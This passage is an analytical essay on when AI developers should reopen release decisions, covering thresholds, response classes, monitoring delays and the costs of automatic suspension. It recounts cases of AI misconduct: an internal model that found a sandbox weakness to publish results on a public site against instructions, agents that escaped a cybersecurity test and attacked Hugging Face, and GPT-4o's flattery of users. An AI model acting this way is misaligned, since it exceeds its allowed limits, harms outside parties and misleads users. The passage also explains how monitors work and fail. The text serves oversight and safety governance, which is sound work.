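The main signals are reports of misuse, a reliable bypass of the safeguards, unexpected behaviour by the model, and outside research that contradicts the developer's tests. A large developer gets far too many of these to reopen a release decision each time, so it has to settle beforehand how serious a signal must be to reopen the decision, who judges that, how long they have, and what happens next. Unless a named person is responsible, everyone who sees the signal can assume that someone else is dealing with it. That person also needs a deadline, because otherwise an investigation can drag on while the model stays on sale.

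Tarn Labs, the invented developer of Osprey 2, might expand its triggers like this:

| Signal | Threshold | Owner | Deadline | Response if the problem remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse report | Good evidence that a user got substantial help with a serious attack | Head of security | 24 hours | Only vetted customers keep the cyber functions |
| Bypass of safeguards | It works on most kinds of forbidden request | Head of security | 72 hours | Tarn withholds the affected function |
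| Unexpected behaviour | The model affects outside systems without permission | Head of evaluations | 1 hour | Tarn switches off the tools involved |
| Outside research | Someone beats Tarn's own cyberattack score by 10 points | Head of evaluations | 14 days to repeat the test | The signatories decide again |

In O'Brien and colleagues' example for biological weapons, the threshold is demonstrable evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes similar skills to design. Staff then call an emergency meeting and move everyone except safety-critical customers to an older model until they fix the problem. Including the harmless organism is sensible, since proof of a real pathogen may come too late. But the example has no deadline. The paper suggests a security operations centre, a team that watches a company's systems around the clock,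 as the owner.

The main difficulty with bypasses is agreeing on how serious each one is. In September 2026 OpenAI said that a rapid-response team would investigate new findings at any hour, and that it was working with other companies on a common rating system. Shared ratings would make thresholds easier to compare between developers, though each developer would still have to say what it does at each rating.

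### Responses from mild to severe

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible responses into five classes:

| Response | Examples | Most useful when |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban an account; serve only approved customers | The developer can identify the abusers, or the customers it trusts |
| Limit access | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | The harm grows with the volume of use |
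| Remove capabilities or features | Filter outputs; stop customers fine-tuning the model; limit how far it can act alone | One ability causes the danger |
| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications; cut off web browsing and other tools | The model is unsafe only in certain settings |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model; power it off; destroy it | Narrower measures cannot contain the danger |

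The order is approximate. Limiting service to approved customers may affect far more people than removing one feature, and a developer can combine several measures.

Narrow measures can also fail. In another of the paper's cases, attackers use a leaked model to defeat the filters on a stronger one. The developer considers keeping the stronger model available only to approved customers, but decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model completely. Going back to an older model doesn't help either if that model has the same fault.

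Someone also has to be able to act at once. In a third case, a model starts hijacking other users' requests in the middle of the night, while the chief executive is asleep. The head of the security shift follows a written plan and shuts the model down without further approval. The paper compares this shared authority to the cord on a Toyota production line, which lets any worker stop the line. Such authority fits well with a rule that several people can halt a release but only one can approve it.

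These responses mostly depend on the developer controlling access to the model. If it has published the weights, anyone with a copy can run the model, remove the filters and ignore a ban. The developer can stop hosting its own copy and publish a warning, but it cannot recall the others. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open models from their framework. They suggest that cloud companies could help to detect and shut down harmful uses of any model, because large-scale use requires a lot of rented computing power. This would do little about a small group that needs only a few machines. Signals that appear after the weights are published can hardly reverse the release, though they can still inform the developer's next decision. Stolen weights cause the same problem, and so can a partner that holds a copy, unless its contract obliges it to follow the developer's restrictions.

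### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

Before launch, the model did well on automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

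The trial with users was poor evidence on this point because people tend to like being flattered. User approval was part of the training as well as the test, since one of the changes in the update had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this change helped cause the problem.

A small trial can also miss rare harms. Suppose a fault seriously hurts one user in 100,000. A trial with 50,000 people would have only about a 39% chance of including anyone it would hurt. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the fault would seriously hurt about 5,000 people in a week of general use.

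The update started to reach users on Thursday 24 April and had reached everyone by Friday. OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI describes no threshold that the feedback had to cross, so it seems to have made a fresh judgement, and fairly quickly. It helped that the fault was conspicuous and the old version was still available. Some harms take longer to discover. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the episode appeared three months after the rollback, prompted by Kashmir Hill's article *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling*.

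OpenAI also changed which problems could block a launch. Previously, the tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception and hallucination (making things up) mainly tracked progress. OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the trial with users had gone well. This gives worried testers much more influence, but OpenAI did not say how many must be worried or who decides whether they are right.

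### An internal model that OpenAI withdrew and restored

Internal use can produce the same kinds of signal before any customer is at risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company gave to some of its staff that year. In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it also found instructions to publish them on a public site. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published the results on the site.

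OpenAI withdrew the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions and built a monitor that examines a whole session, because steps that look harmless one at a time can be harmful together. Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

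This is a good example of a reversible release, but the evidence for restoring access was weaker than it sounds. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and a replay of known failures cannot show how the monitor handles new ones. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. It did no damage because it timed out. A developer should rate such an action by what it would have done if it had not timed out.

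The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This is convenient, but the user wants the task finished and may approve too readily.

### Missed signals before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier signals:

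| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity on the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
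| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day connected the agents to the attack |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after staff decided to let the test continue. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

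On 27 June the staff had an alert and investigated it, so more alerts would not necessarily have helped. They were testing hacking skills and could easily have seen hacking as normal. A prior rule to stop the test whenever an agent acted outside its assigned environment would have left them no such judgement to make. The rule would also have stopped some harmless tests, but delaying a test is much less disruptive than withdrawing a product.

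The restart on 7 July was probably the worse mistake. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about but had not understood why the agents were exploiting them, and the agents found another way out the next day. A condition for restarting should cover the model's behaviour as well as the flaw it exploited.

A mild restriction, such as a limit on effort per task with permission to give up, might also have helped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. The agents that drove the attack had also spent enormous effort on their tasks. A limit would have removed much of the reason to look for answers elsewhere.

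METR (2026) investigated the incident without payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning in May and the six days before OpenAI noticed the attack. Those events are the most useful for designing triggers for reopening a release decision, but they are also the ones outsiders know least about.

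### What the 2026 pauses required

OpenAI paused work several times that year:

| What OpenAI paused | Basis for the pause | What it required before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to the long-running model | Judgement after incidents | New tests, better training, a session monitor and a replay |
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, after the July attack | Judgement after the attack | A check of each type of work, with stronger isolation where needed |
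| Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Judgement, after the attack and early findings about Astra | Hardened and attack-tested research systems, wider monitoring |
| Astra work that fell short of stricter security, from 7 August | The Preparedness Framework | Proof that each piece of work met the new standard |
| The largest planned training run, until 28 August | Judgement about future models | New safety and security requirements, with smaller runs to gather evidence |
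| Training and evaluation of the most capable models, in late September | Judgement after another escape | Extra blocks in two independent layers |

OpenAI clearly tied only the Astra pause to a rule it had already published, and Axios likewise described that slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI cites no earlier rule that required the other pauses. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents the training pause as time needed to meet the company's own rising standards.

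OpenAI stopped valuable work without a rule requiring it to, which is some evidence for trusting judgement. But the first pauses came after incidents, and the July attack had already harmed another company. A rule set in advance would have been most useful in June, when the signals were weaker and stopping looked unnecessary.

Most of the conditions for resuming were also new, and they had the same weakness as the standard for Astra's release, because OpenAI wrote or strengthened them while waiting to meet them. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe, ideally with outside testers involved, but they don't say exactly what the bar should be. A pause without a stated condition can also go on indefinitely, as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra might.

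### How fast OpenAI says it can react

OpenAI has since tested its expanded monitoring on recordings of the July attack. Business Today reports that in this test the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the escape of 20 September, live monitoring raised the alert within 15 minutes.

Both figures are OpenAI's own. The replay is the weaker evidence, because OpenAI had tuned the monitors it used in its investigation to recognise the behaviour in this incident. If the replayed system shared that tuning, the replay was partly testing it on behaviour it had already been tuned to recognise. The September figure comes from only one real case, and detection times can be measured only for escapes that someone notices.

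Which systems are monitored may matter more than how fast the monitoring is, since even a fast monitor can't help if it isn't switched on. In July, according to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that drove the attack, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

An alert does not stop an activity by itself. OpenAI aims to raise one within 30 minutes, and staff then have 30 minutes to clear a serious one, so a dangerous activity could run for about an hour even if everyone meets the targets. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts the process immediately if staff miss their deadline. OpenAI says only that staff are expected to pause it, and in September they took about two and a half hours to do so.

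### Automatic suspension and its costs

An automatic stop would remove this delay. O'Brien and colleagues recommend it where people would react too slowly, for example to keep instructions for a pathogen from reaching a user. They compare it to the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. They also want people to be able to intervene, because nobody can write a threshold for every danger.

False alarms are the main difficulty. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) gives second-hand figures for OpenAI's earlier monitoring of its internal coding agents. Over five months, tens of millions of sessions produced no alerts at the highest level and about 1,000 at a moderate level (around seven a day), many of them from deliberate tests. A company could easily pause seven sessions a day, but it could not suspend a whole model that often.

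Even with a good monitor, most alarms will be false if real danger is rare. Suppose one session in a million is dangerous, and the monitor flags every dangerous session but also one in 10,000 harmless ones. Ten million sessions would produce 10 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 1% of the alarms would be real.

Whether to stop automatically then depends on what the stop affects. Let *q* be the share of alarms that are real, *h* the harm a real danger does per hour, *t* the hours a person needs to respond, and *c* the cost of a false stop. An automatic stop is worthwhile if *q* × *h* × *t* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *c*. With these invented figures, it takes a person one hour to respond:

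| What stops | Cost of a false stop | Harm per hour that justifies it if 1% of alarms are real | If 50% are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | $20 | $1,980 | $20 |
| The whole service | $5 million | $495 million | $5 million |

A developer should let software pause single sessions readily, but suspend a whole service only on much better evidence, such as alarms from several monitors that work in different ways. Between these extremes, the software could switch off one tool or move users to an older model while a person investigates.

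OpenAI already stops some customers' work in this way. It warned that its safeguards for Astra may slow or halt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). OpenAI says that if the monitor for misaligned behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in software that customers have built on the model, the task stops. A business that runs agents overnight might find in the morning that nothing got done. Asking the user is reasonable when the model may have exceeded its instructions, but it is useless against misuse because an attacker would approve the action.

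Withdrawing a whole model does much more damage. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on them. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to withdraw models as more products depend on them, and warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cost lives. Customers can lose a supplier suddenly, as they did in the government-ordered suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

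The harm from suspending a model depends largely on preparation. Before hospitals, emergency services and energy companies start using the model, the developer can agree with them on a backup, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. It can also keep a list of customers who retain access during a partial suspension and warn them first. It should exclude safety suspensions from its uptime guarantees, or it will have a contractual incentive to restore a dangerous model. Even with these preparations, the developer will lose business if customers switch to a competitor. The paper suggests a shared insurance fund that would cover part of a developer's losses, with rules against free riders.

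Better records would help settle how much to automate. For each serious alarm, developers could publish when the activity started, when the alert came, when the activity stopped, whether the alarm was real and what work the alarm interrupted. But if only 1% of alarms are real, 1,000 records would include about ten real dangers, which is too few to tell whether automatic stops prevent much harm.

Outside testers should stage harmless incidents without warning the staff on duty. Even if the monitors caught all of 60 staged incidents, the true miss rate for incidents of that kind could still be about 5%. Testers could randomly assign half the incidents to an automatic stop and half to human review, then compare how far the agents got in each group. If reviewers usually stopped the agents before they reached an outside system, developers could leave the larger suspensions to the reviewers. If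 the agents usually reached one first, automatic suspension would be worth many false alarms, provided the customers who depend on the model had tested their backups.
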